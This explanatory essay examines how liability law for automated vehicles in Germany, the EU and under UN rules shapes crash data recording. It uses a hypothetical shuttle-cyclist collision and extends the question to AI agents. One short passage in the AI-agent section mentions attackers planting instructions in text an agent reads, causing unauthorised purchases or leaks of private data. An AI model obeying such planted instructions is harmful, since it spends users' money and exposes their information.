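# How liability law for automated vehicles shapes the decision records that autonomous AI must keep

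## Decision records and the rules on who pays

A decision record is stored data that others can use to establish what an autonomous system perceived, what it did and, where possible, why. Liability law is the set of rules courts and insurers use to decide who compensates an injured person. Automated vehicles connect the two because police cannot question a steering computer after a crash as they would a human driver. Lawmakers in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have had to decide who is responsible for such a vehicle and what data it must keep. New UN rules, which UN News (2026) reported in June, set common safety requirements for automated driving. Developers of AI systems that act only through software now face a similar problem.

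In a hypothetical collision, a driverless shuttle carrying four passengers is following its usual route through a town centre at 18 km/h on a dry evening. A delivery van blocks the lane. The shuttle pulls out to pass it, and its front corner hits a cyclist crossing from a side street just beyond the van. The cyclist falls and breaks a collarbone. The passengers feel a bump, but no airbag inflates. In a control room, an employee of the company that runs the shuttle is watching six vehicles and can approve a manoeuvre when one gets stuck. The cyclist remembers a clear road and a shuttle that swung out without warning. The company thinks the cyclist rode out without looking.

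A court would want to know at least five things: whether the driving software or the employee who may have approved the pass was in control, what the sensors detected and when, what the software commanded, how the shuttle actually moved, and which version of the software was running. The shuttle's movement can differ from the command if the brakes are worn. The software version is easy to overlook. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for the UK Department for Transport of what low-speed automated vehicles should record, Chapman (2022) warns that regular software and map updates could change a vehicle's safety drastically. By the time an expert examines the shuttle, it may no longer drive the way it did that evening.

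### Who is driving, and how

Engineers sort driving automation into Levels 0 to 5, and the disputes over control mostly concern Levels 2, 3 and 4. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the person behind the wheel is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart from SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels. At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) takes over, but a person must take the wheel back when prompted. An ADS is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. At Level 4 the system performs the whole task even if the human fails to respond, according to Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. The invented shuttle is a Level 4 vehicle.

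These levels describe the roles that designers intend, which people do not always follow. In an example from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The levels also do not determine who is liable in a lawsuit. The legal scholar Burke Robertson (2024) argues that the human in a partly automated car should not bear full liability for a task that the design makes them share. If a driver trusted the system too much and could not take over in time, Burke Robertson expects the carmaker to be primarily liable, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's own fault.

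Sometimes it is unclear even whether the automated system was on during a crash. On 27 February 2026, a Tokyo city shuttle bus with a Level 2 system hit the kerb of a median strip. According to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*, an entry in a register of automated-vehicle incidents, the city could not say whether the bus was in automated or manual mode. Under SAE's definitions, the human was the driver either way. The answer still mattered to the city because it was about to start another trial with the same type of system, which it postponed.

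An ADS drives in three stages. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning predicts where those objects will go and chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Action turns the plan into steering and braking commands.

Suppose the shuttle's data show that perception registered a moving object of unknown type beyond the van 1.9 seconds before contact. At 0.8 seconds it classified the object as a cyclist. At 0.6 seconds planning requested hard braking, and at 0.4 seconds the shuttle began to slow. At 18 km/h a vehicle covers 5 metres a second, so the shuttle was about 9 metres from the point of contact when it first registered the object. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop, plus 1 metre for the 0.2 seconds between request and response. If planning had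 requested hard braking when the object was first registered, the shuttle could have stopped with more than 5 metres to spare. The sensors and brakes worked. The fault, if there was one, was that the planning software did not slow the shuttle as it approached an object it had not yet identified.

SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends collecting 39 data elements so that investigators can learn what the ADS "saw" and "did". The cyclist's case depends largely on how the system went from perception to action, which is harder to record.

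### What the cyclist must prove

Fault liability is a duty to compensate that depends on proof of carelessness (negligence) or intent. The US National Academies note that lawsuits against drivers typically rest on negligence. Our cyclist has no driver to sue and must show that someone else was careless. That might be the employee who approved the pass without looking, or a manager who gave one employee six shuttles to watch. The evidence would be the time and content of the approval and what the control-room screens displayed at that moment. The cyclist could also accuse the manufacturer of negligence. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms* explains that the claimant must then prove the manufacturer failed to use reasonable care in planning or designing the product. The evidence for that is in the developer's test results and design documents, not in any recorder on the vehicle.

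Under strict liability, the cyclist doesn't have to prove carelessness, and has to prove little more than the injury and that the shuttle's operation caused it. German law places this kind of liability on a vehicle's holder, roughly the person or company that runs it for their own account. A position log and some motion data would be enough to prove that this shuttle was there and struck the bicycle. More detailed data may be more useful to the defence, because a court can reduce the award if camera footage shows the cyclist riding out without looking. The company's insurer may also want the data for a later dispute over whether the manufacturer should reimburse it.

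Product liability requires a producer to compensate for harm caused by a defective product. The cyclist must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but often doesn't have to prove carelessness. This is why American lawyers speak of "strict products liability", and Wittenberg, writing on US law, calls the burden of proof relatively relaxed. That may be optimistic for software. According to Mobility Engineering, a claimant who alleges a design defect must prove that the manufacturer failed to weigh alternatives and trade-offs properly, which looks a lot like proving carelessness.

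Here the case depends mainly on the sequence from 1.9 seconds onwards. The software version also matters, because an expert would need the same version to rerun the scene. How closely the expert must examine the software is debatable. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, cites earlier deaths from faulty software in which fault could be established without finding the faulty line of code. If the same holds here, the cyclist's lawyer could go far towards proving fault just by showing that more than a second passed between the shuttle registering something and braking.

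### Four kinds of record

Most modern cars carry a crash recorder, the event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of vehicle motion and safety-system data around an impact. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* lists its usual triggers as an airbag deployment or excessive deceleration. Hitting a bicycle may cause neither, because a bicycle is so light. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, warn that collisions with pedestrians or cyclists may not trigger an EDR recording, so the shuttle's crash recorder could well be empty. Even a full recording would not show who was in control. From Level 3 upwards, according to *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an EDR helps assign responsibility only if another device records this.

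That other device is the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), a log of what the automated driving system (ADS) did. It stores occurrence flags, which are timestamped entries showing that a listed event took place, such as the system switching on or a collision. In the design that Chen and Hynd describe, a triggering event also makes it save repeated measurements over a short period (time-series data). Doherty (2021) quotes the UN mandate for this work, under which the data should help to establish the cause of a crash and the status of the system and the driver. In Great Britain, a flag showing that the ADS was driving would direct the claim towards the authorised self-driving entity, the company legally responsible for how the vehicle drives itself.

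Small design choices in such a log can decide a case. Chapman calculated that if a DSSAD stores its status twice a second, the time when control switched between the driver and the system is uncertain by up to half a second, and suggested timestamping each change instead. In the shuttle's sequence, less than half a second passed between recognising a cyclist and starting to brake.

A raw sensor log holds the camera images and the radar and lidar returns. Only this log would let an expert check whether the cyclist was visible more than 1.9 seconds before contact but missed by the software. SAE International's *J3197* (2020), a recommended format for ADS data, treats sensor data as a source of information when there is no human driver. The log is also bulky and contains footage of bystanders. Chapman lists privacy, commercial sensitivity and the volume of data among the problems regulators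 still had to address.

Companies also send reports to regulators, which are a different sort of evidence because an employee writes them after the event. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach struck a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into the front of a stationary Waymo robotaxi. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account to the US road safety regulator. In it, Waymo describes who moved where and confirms that the Level 4 system was in autonomous mode, but gives no detection times. The account is enough for a regulator to count crashes, but a court would need the underlying logs to decide whether the software reacted too late.

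### Recording, retention, disclosure, explanation

Even if a vehicle carries all of these recorders, the cyclist may have no data to show a judge, because the duty to record data is separate from the duty to retain it. The retention period is how long a record must be kept before someone may or must delete it. If the cyclist spends three months in treatment before seeing a lawyer, the shuttle may already have overwritten its log. The crash itself can also destroy data, and Chapman wanted liability rules to include a fallback for that case.

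Even when a crash record survives, a claimant may have difficulty obtaining it. Chapman found that Toyota, General Motors and several other makers had begun to save camera images around a crash in their 2020 models, but that outsiders could get them only from the manufacturer and with legal authority. Private settlements also limit disclosure. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* notes that companies often settle product liability claims under nondisclosure agreements, which also slows the growth of precedent. A manufacturer's duty to inform a regulator may not help a claimant either. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the draft UN rules as treating on-board recording and the manufacturer's reports to authorities as separate requirements.

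Explaining why the system acted as it did takes further work on the data. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes algorithms that structure data from driving operations and generate an explanation that an ordinary user can follow.

Two incidents in Gothenburg illustrate the difference this makes. After an October 2025 incident with an autonomous bus led to a damage claim, the bus's operator, Vy, asked the software supplier how the incident could be attributed to obstacle avoidance alone. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* reports that the column for the supplier's answers is empty in the released copy. In May 2026 a tram ran into the back of another of Vy's autonomous buses. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* cites Vy's investigation, which found that the bus had braked from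 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds, with the tram about 12 metres behind. These figures describe the braking but don't establish whether the system needed to brake that hard for an oncoming tour bus near the centre line.

### Systems with no vehicle

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. An agent told to find a cheaper supplier and place an order might search the web, compare prices, log in to an account and pay. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counted a product as an agent only if it could work without continuous user input, break a broad goal into steps, change its surroundings through tools and handle vague instructions. What an agent can access depends on its tools. ChatGPT, for example, can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool that gives it access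 (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026).

AI agents also cause harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the examples of an unauthorised purchase and a leak of private information, either of which an attacker could cause by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. A leak involves no impact and may go unnoticed for weeks, so a recorder that saves data only around an impact would not be triggered. Control can also be harder to trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one agent asking another to delete a file, after which it may be unclear who is responsible.

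AI agent products differ in how much they let users see. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 10 gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions and visible reasoning, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. Which of the duties to record, retain, disclose and explain make sense for a system that has no vehicle or road, and often no visible collision?

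## Germany: the vehicle's holder keeps the data

If the shuttle had hit the cyclist in a German town, the company that runs it would be the first to pay. Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (StVG, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), makes a vehicle's holder strictly liable for injury or damage that its operation causes. Parliament kept this rule when it allowed driverless vehicles on the roads in 2021, and it also required the holder to store the vehicle's data. The cyclist would therefore have to ask for evidence from the company that owes the compensation.

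### Holder, technical supervisor and manufacturer

A holder is not liable under section 7 if force majeure caused the accident, but a software fault would hardly count as force majeure. For autonomous driving, section 12 caps compensation at €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and at €2 million for property, double the usual limits. Compensation for a broken collarbone would be far below the cap, but after a crash with many serious injuries, some victims might have to claim outside the Act, where they would need much better data to prove fault or a defect.

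Section 8 exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground from strict liability, but the exemption does not cover an autonomous vehicle in autonomous operation. If the shuttle's top speed were 20 km/h, the cyclist's claim under section 7 would depend on whether the autonomous function was on, which a log of activation times could show.

The implementing ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), makes motor liability insurance a condition of registration. Since 2021 the holder's policy must also cover the technical supervisor, the person who can remotely deactivate a driverless vehicle or approve a manoeuvre for it. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), concluded that holder liability leaves no gap in the protection of accident victims, but found that the division of responsibility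 between insurers and manufacturers was unresolved.

In the cyclist's case, the technical supervisor is the employee in the control room. The ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering or technician's qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. Watching six shuttles at once is not in itself a breach, because the Act requires the vehicles to be able to drive without constant monitoring.

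Under sections 1e and 1f, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must come to a safe stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor data for judging it. The supervisor should clear the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and traffic safety is not at risk. Even after clearance, the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, so the employee's approval would not excuse the software's failure to detect the cyclist. The Act does not extend strict liability to the supervisor, so a claim against the employee would still require proof of carelessness.

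The holder must maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The AFGBV also requires a check every day before service and a full inspection every 90 days. The holder must keep the maintenance and inspection reports for six months and then delete them immediately. An injured person normally has at least three years to sue, so the holder could have to delete a report of worn brakes well before the claim expires.

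The manufacturer has to assess the vehicle's risks, secure it against attack, offer training and declare that it meets the technical requirements, but these duties do not make the manufacturer strictly liable under the Act. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2017), had called for strict manufacturer liability when parliament was debating the earlier rules for cars with a driver. In 2021 vzbv objected that the new law overburdened private holders, who would be liable for both the driving system and the supervisor. The government had assumed in its bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag (the federal parliament) in March 2021, that private citizens would not be holders of such vehicles for the foreseeable future.

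### Thirteen kinds of data, four occasions

Paragraph 1 of section 1g lists the data that the holder must store:

- the vehicle identification number
- position
- the number and times of uses, activations and deactivations of the autonomous function
- the number and times of clearances for alternative manoeuvres
- system-monitoring data, including the software version
- environmental and weather conditions
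- network data, such as transmission delay and bandwidth
- which safety systems were on or off, their condition, and what triggered them
- acceleration, both lengthways and sideways
- speed
- the status of the lights
- the power supply
- commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside

Paragraph 2 lists four occasions for storing the data, which are an intervention by the technical supervisor, a conflict scenario such as an accident or near-accident, an unplanned lane change or swerve, and a disturbance in operation. The shuttle's crash would fit at least one of these even though no airbag inflated. Its move around the van, before the cyclist appeared, might also have counted as an unplanned swerve.

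How the two paragraphs fit together is disputed. Paragraph 1 applies "during operation" of the vehicle, which could mean the whole time it is driving, but then paragraph 2 seems to have no purpose. Paragraph 2 could instead limit the duty to the four occasions, but then part of paragraph 1's list makes little sense. Switching on the autonomous function is not one of the occasions, so a recorder that saved data only on those occasions would miss most of the activations that paragraph 1 requires it to count.

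The ordinance offers support for both readings. Annex 2 of the AFGBV requires recording during operation "on the occasions" named in paragraph 2, which supports the narrow reading. Annex 1, however, describes a data store that records both on events and during operation, and the first of its three illustrated cases is an ordinary trip on which nothing happens. The narrow reading seems stronger, since the ordinance leaves the exact times of storage to Annex 2 and the Act expressly allows an ordinance to settle them. Under that reading, though, a near-accident that the software does not recognise as one may leave no data.

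Annex 2 also prescribes formats, some of them coarse. Activation times are in whole seconds. Position is a series of points at which the vehicle changed direction. Weather means temperature, brightness and whether the wipers were on. For information sent from outside, the holder stores only metadata such as its source, size and transmission time, though commands are stored as sent. The annex sets no sampling rate for speed or acceleration and no minimum period before an event. (The EU's type-approval rules have their own data lists.)

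The AFGBV treats its list of data to be stored as exhaustive, so the prescribed recorder is not meant to become a log of camera images or detected objects. The ordinance's own list of finable offences does not include failing to store the data, although it does include failing to give the federal authority documents it needs for market surveillance.

### Who may see the data, and for how long

Section 1g gives four groups besides the holder some form of access to the data. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, can collect the data to monitor safe operation. The authorities that approve operating areas can collect them to check that an area is suitable and that the holder is meeting the conditions. Both can also obtain the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. The KBA may pass non-personal data to universities, research institutes and public planning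 bodies for purposes such as accident research. Under paragraph 7, third parties can demand information from the holder if they need the data to make, settle or resist a claim arising from an accident involving the vehicle.

| Who has the data | Permitted use | When they must delete the data |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Storage, and disclosure to those entitled | Section 1g sets no period |
| KBA | Monitoring safe operation | Once no longer needed, and at most three years after the vehicle leaves service |
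| Authorities approving operating areas | Checking the area and the conditions of approval | Same as the KBA |
| Researchers | Traffic research in the public interest, with non-personal data | Section 1g sets no specific period |
| Third parties with a claim | Making, settling or resisting the claim | Once no longer needed, and at the latest when the claim becomes time-barred |

The empty space in the holder's row matters most to the cyclist, because Section 1g obliges the holder to store data but sets no minimum retention period. General data-protection law encourages deleting personal data that nobody needs. A holder who knows about an injury would have good reason to keep the log, and destroying it might look bad in court, but a clear retention period would be a more reliable safeguard. Any copy the KBA had requested could survive much longer, but paragraph 7 gives the cyclist a right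 only against the holder.

Paragraph 7 is also hard to reconcile with the ordinance. Under section 15 of the AFGBV, only the KBA and the competent authority may collect and use the stored data, and only to check compliance with the approval. Under Annex 1, only those authorities may download data through the vehicle's diagnostic port, and the data store's sole purpose is to improve road safety. An ordinance cannot remove a right that an Act of parliament grants, so the cyclist's claim should survive. In practice, the cyclist would probably receive only what the holder extracts and hands over, with no right to connect an expert's own equipment to the shuttle.

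### The older rule for cars with a driver

Germany introduced a recording duty in 2017 for cars now classed as Level 3. The person who switches on the automated system in such a car is still legally its driver. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but must take over immediately when the system prompts them or when the need is obvious. Whether a driver was at fault therefore depends heavily on when the driver was in control and when the system was.

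To answer that question, section 63a requires the car to store the time and its satellite position when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system has a technical fault. The car does not have to store speed, braking or weather. In the 2017 legislation, section 63b leaves it to a later ordinance to decide who must store the data and where the storage device is located, whereas section 1g names the holder as the one who must store the data.

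The older rule is much clearer about retention. It requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident. The holder must also arrange for third parties to receive the data if they need it for a claim.

Even a three-year retention period can end slightly before the deadline for suing. Under the German Civil Code, the usual limitation period is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the injured person learned of it. After a crash on 10 March 2027, a victim who knew at once whom to sue would normally have until the end of 2030. If the three years in section 63a run from the crash, the data would be deleted in March 2030, more than nine months earlier.

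Few cars now generate such records. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for Level 3 systems, but both announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and weak demand, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Level 4 trials in public transport continue in many German cities.

### Data protection and the case for change

Data-protection objections began with the 2017 rule, when vzbv warned of a "boundless" data recorder that would amount to bulk data retention. That fear looks exaggerated for section 63a as enacted, which lists only a few moments to record, but the concern is stronger for section 1g. If the holder must record continuously, the position log shows where a vehicle went all day, and if one family uses the vehicle, it would show where the family went. The log of clearances also shows how quickly and how often an employee approved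 manoeuvres.

Kleemann and Arzt (2023) examine both recording rules in a study of data protection in autonomous vehicles. They discuss when vehicle data are personal, who is legally responsible for processing them and what legal basis permits it. Responsibility is especially hard to assign under section 1g because the holder must store the data, but the manufacturer designs the recorder, and reading it through the diagnostic port requires the manufacturer's software. To address this, the Act requires the manufacturer to make it possible in practice for the holder to store the data.

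Section 1g also requires the vehicle's software to offer the holder choices about how it stores and transmits data. This is hard to reconcile with the holder's legal duty to store certain data. The sensible reading is that the settings cover other data and how data is stored, but the wording does not make this clear.

Parliament did narrow the bill by limiting researchers to non-personal data, a change set out in a committee report that the Deutscher Bundestag published in May 2021. The committee did not adopt a more ambitious proposal from the hearings, under which a neutral trustee would collect the data, anonymise them and pass them to those entitled. A trustee would also have helped the cyclist, because the opponent would not have controlled the evidence.

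The Bundesregierung's evaluation of the 2017 rules, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), came too early to draw on much German experience. In an earlier answer printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government said that no cars with the functions covered by these rules were registered in Germany. Section 1l requires the transport ministry to evaluate the driverless rules, including their compatibility with data protection, after the end of 2023 and to report to parliament. The ministry can evaluate them again by 2030 if necessary.

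An amendment in May 2026 replaced the term "highly or fully automated" with "automated" but kept the 13 categories of data and the four occasions for storing it. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, the KBA's president, Damm (2026), supported the new terminology and asked for further changes. His examples were driving and rest times and faster approvals, and did not include data storage. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, calls for rules that would make Level 4 functions realistic in private cars. Ordinary car owners would then become holders with the storage duties of section 1g, which the 2021 bill assumed would not happen.

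### What the cyclist could obtain

Suppose the cyclist writes to the shuttle company a month after the crash and asks for the data under paragraph 7. The Act normally requires an injured person to report the accident to the holder within two months of learning about the damage and who is liable for it. The company already knew about the crash, so even a cyclist who reported it late after three months in treatment would not lose the claim for missing the deadline.

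Section 7 requires no proof of carelessness, so the company might argue that the cyclist does not need the data. That argument would be weak if the company also claimed that the cyclist rode out without looking. Paragraph 7 covers data needed to make or resist a claim connected with the accident. As worded, this includes a claim against the manufacturer.

If the company complied, the cyclist would learn when the autonomous function was switched on, whether and when the employee cleared the manoeuvre, and which software version was running. Speed and acceleration data might show the shuttle slowing from 5 to about 3 metres a second just before impact. But the shuttle braked for only 0.4 seconds, so if the recorder stored speed only once a second, which Annex 2 does not rule out, it might have no reading from the braking.

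The log would also contain little evidence of the employee's conduct. Paragraph 1 covers commands sent to the vehicle, but not the images or other data the vehicle sent to the control room. Without those, a court could establish when the employee pressed a button but not whether the screen showed a cyclist at the time.

The largest omission is data on perception and planning. None of the 13 categories covers what objects the system detected, how it classified them, which path it planned or how much braking it commanded. The entry for an emergency braking system could show that it was active and what triggered it, but not why it intervened so late. The cyclist's best argument is that the shuttle could have stopped if it had braked when it first registered a moving object, but the data that support this argument are not on the list. The argument holds even for gentle braking at 2.4 metres per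 second squared, the value the ordinance uses for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers.

Some of the ordinance's safety standards can't be checked against its record for the same reason. Annex 1 requires a driverless vehicle to keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds from anyone with right of way, unless the manufacturer justifies a different value. At a German junction without signs, a cyclist coming from the right would usually have right of way. An expert would need the cyclist's position and speed to calculate the time to collision, but section 1g covers only the shuttle's.

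Other records may better explain what happened. If a minimal risk manoeuvre brought the shuttle to a safe stop after the impact, section 14 of the AFGBV requires the supervisor to investigate and document what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary. The KBA can also demand access to the manufacturer's software and algorithms for market surveillance. Paragraph 7 entitles the cyclist to neither the supervisor's findings nor the software, so a lawyer who wanted to know why the shuttle kept going for more than a second would have to get the perception data from the manufacturer by some other legal route.

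## UN and EU technical rules: what the recorder stores

German law specifies which data the holder must store, but a manufacturer that wants to sell the shuttle across Europe must also build its recorder to UN and EU technical rules. These rules govern type approval, the process in which an authority approves a vehicle design before it can be sold. They determine much of the evidence available after a crash, because a manufacturer has little reason to install a recorder that nobody requires, but they do not settle who pays. The early rules mainly required a log of who was driving, and the newest also require camera images.

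### From lane keeping to driverless vehicles

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) first made the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) compulsory in *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), on automated lane keeping. UNECE's World Forum for vehicle rules has members well beyond Europe. Automated lane keeping is a Level 3 function, so the recorder logs events that show whether the human or the system was driving, such as activation, deactivation and requests to take over. Germany's section 63a requires similar records.

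The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU rules for vehicles with no driver to hand over to, such as driverless shuttles. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. For Level 3 cars, the EU relies on Regulation 157.

In June 2026 the World Forum approved two broader texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the Forum voted on Regulation 185 at its session of 22–26 June, and the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

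There are two texts because there are two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's type approvals, so a manufacturer can use a Regulation 185 approval from one country in the others. Under a 1998 agreement, a global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so explains why to the World Forum in writing. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, so Regulation 26 will affect recorders there only if US authorities write it into their own rules.

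Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. In June, UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. Individual countries can still opt out or start later. For now, the shuttle's recorder would have to meet the EU regulation of 2022.

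### Seventeen occurrences

Section 9 of Annex II to the EU regulation lists 17 occurrences that the automated driving system (ADS) must record whenever it is active. The right-hand column applies them to the invented shuttle.

| Subject | Occurrences | Likely entries for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Activation or restart; deactivation | Activation at the start of service |
| Remote operator | Request from the ADS; request or input from the operator | Both, if the shuttle asked and the employee approved the pass |
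| Emergency operation | Start; end | Start, when the software requested hard braking |
| Collision | Detected collision; trigger signal from the event data recorder (EDR) | A collision, if the shuttle detected the bump; perhaps no EDR signal |
| Safe stop | Start of a minimal risk manoeuvre; vehicle safely stopped | Both, if the shuttle stopped itself this way after the impact |
| Failure | ADS failure, with a description; vehicle failure | Probably neither |
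| Lane change | Start; end; abandonment | Start, if passing the van counted as a lane change |
| Intentional lane crossing | Start; end | Start, if the shuttle only partly left its lane |

For each occurrence, the system stores a flag, the date, the GPS position, a timestamp and the reason for the occurrence "as appropriate". The record must also show which software version was running. This recorded reason is the closest thing in the log to an explanation, but the regulation does not specify how detailed it must be.

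The timestamp is in whole seconds and may be wrong by up to one second either way. When several entries share a timestamp, the log must show their order. An expert reading the shuttle's log might therefore learn that emergency braking began before the collision, but not that it began 0.6 seconds before. The possible times for a single entry span two seconds, in which the shuttle covers 10 metres at 18 km/h. It was closer than that to the point of contact when it first registered the cyclist. The log would not include that moment, because registering an object is not one of the 17 occurrences.

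The entries about the remote operator are more useful. Under the EU's definition, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre proposed by the ADS only when the vehicle is stationary. If the employee confirmed the pass, the log should show a request followed by an answer, and the shuttle should have been stationary when the answer came. An answer sent while the shuttle was moving would suggest that someone had departed from the approved procedure. These entries do not include speed, however, so the expert would need another source for it. The regulation also requires cameras that let the operator assess the situation inside and around the vehicle, but section 9 does not require anyone to save the images. As under German law, the log would not establish what was on the employee's screen.

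The system has to store the start and end of a lane change or lane crossing only if they fall within 30 seconds before an emergency operation, a detected collision, an abandoned lane change or an EDR trigger. This presumably stops ordinary manoeuvres from filling the memory. But if the bump was too light for the shuttle to detect, and the software did not class the late braking as an emergency operation, the recorder could drop the entry for pulling out around the van.

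Applying the regulation's own safety standards takes better data than this. In town, the ADS must avoid hitting an unobstructed cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the cyclist from view, the ADS must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, which a shuttle travelling at 18 km/h could do only by stopping. To decide which standard applied, an expert would need to know whether the van had hidden the cyclist and how fast the cyclist was riding, but none of the 17 occurrences covers either fact.

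### How long the log lasts

The EU regulation sets no retention period. When the memory is full, the system overwrites the oldest entries first unless a law requires it to keep them. A footnote recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, enough for six months of use at about 14 entries a day. The regulation leaves access to the data to EU and national law.

A shuttle in a busy town centre could produce more. If it asked the control room for help 15 times a day and received 15 answers, it would generate 32 entries a day, including one each for activation and deactivation. At that rate, 2,500 timestamps would cover 78 days. The cyclist who spent three months in treatment before seeing a lawyer would be too late, unless the company had copied the log or a national law had required a longer period. Germany's section 1g sets no such period for the holder.

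Data in cars and light vans must remain retrievable after impacts as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests. For buses and heavier goods vehicles, the manufacturer can instead put the storage device through a shock test and mount it where the vehicle's structure protects it. The rule for these larger vehicles protects the data elements "listed in point 9.2", which concerns only lane changes and lane crossings. Read literally, the rule would allow a bus to lose its record of who activated the system and still comply. This looks like a drafting error, and the drafters probably meant point 9.3, which lists the data stored for every occurrence.

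In all vehicles, the data must remain retrievable after the main power supply fails. It must be easy to read through a standard interface, at least the diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. The regulation has only one sentence on tampering, which requires "adequate protection against manipulation" and gives data erasure as an example. A copy outside the vehicle would be a stronger safeguard when the company facing the claim also has the shuttle, but the regulation does not require one.

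### Why the crash extract has no date

If the vehicle also has an EDR, section 9 requires a short extract from the ADS log that can be retrieved with the crash data. The extract covers at least the 30 seconds before the EDR's last trigger. If no listed event occurred in those 30 seconds, it must at least include the last activation and deactivation since the vehicle was powered on. Without that rule, a shuttle that had driven uneventfully for an hour before a crash would produce an empty extract, which would not show whether the ADS had been on.

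The extract must leave out the date, the time of day and anything else that would identify the vehicle, its user or its owner. Instead, each entry gives the time between the occurrence and the EDR trigger, for example "emergency operation, one second before".

The ADS extract probably omits the date and GPS position because EDR data are anonymous. The UN's rules for EDRs in cars and light vans, as published by EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. If the extract included a date and GPS position, anyone who read it alongside the EDR data could work out whose crash it was. Leaving them out lets researchers study how automated vehicles crash without learning who was involved.

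A court, by contrast, must know that the data come from this shuttle and this collision. The full ADS log includes the date and position, so a lawyer would want it as well. If nothing triggered the EDR, the cyclist might have no extract at all.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March but left section 9 unchanged, including its apparent error about buses. The changes mostly concern automated valet parking. Until now, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU, and the European Commission intends to lift that limit for self-parking cars first. The requirement to record the same 17 occurrences could therefore soon apply to far more vehicles, many of them privately owned.

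### What the 2026 UN rules add

The recorder rules in the two new UN texts are based on guidelines that the World Forum endorsed in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). A working group of regulators and industry representatives revised the guidelines, and the drafters moved them into an annex of each text. In GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the revised guidelines cover timestamped events and time-series data.

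The events include the activation and deactivation of an automated driving feature, its fallback responses when it cannot continue, and any departure from the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. The EU's list of 17 occurrences does not include such a departure. If heavy rain took the shuttle outside its permitted conditions, the EU log would include only the consequences, such as a minimal risk manoeuvre, and might have no entry if the shuttle kept driving.

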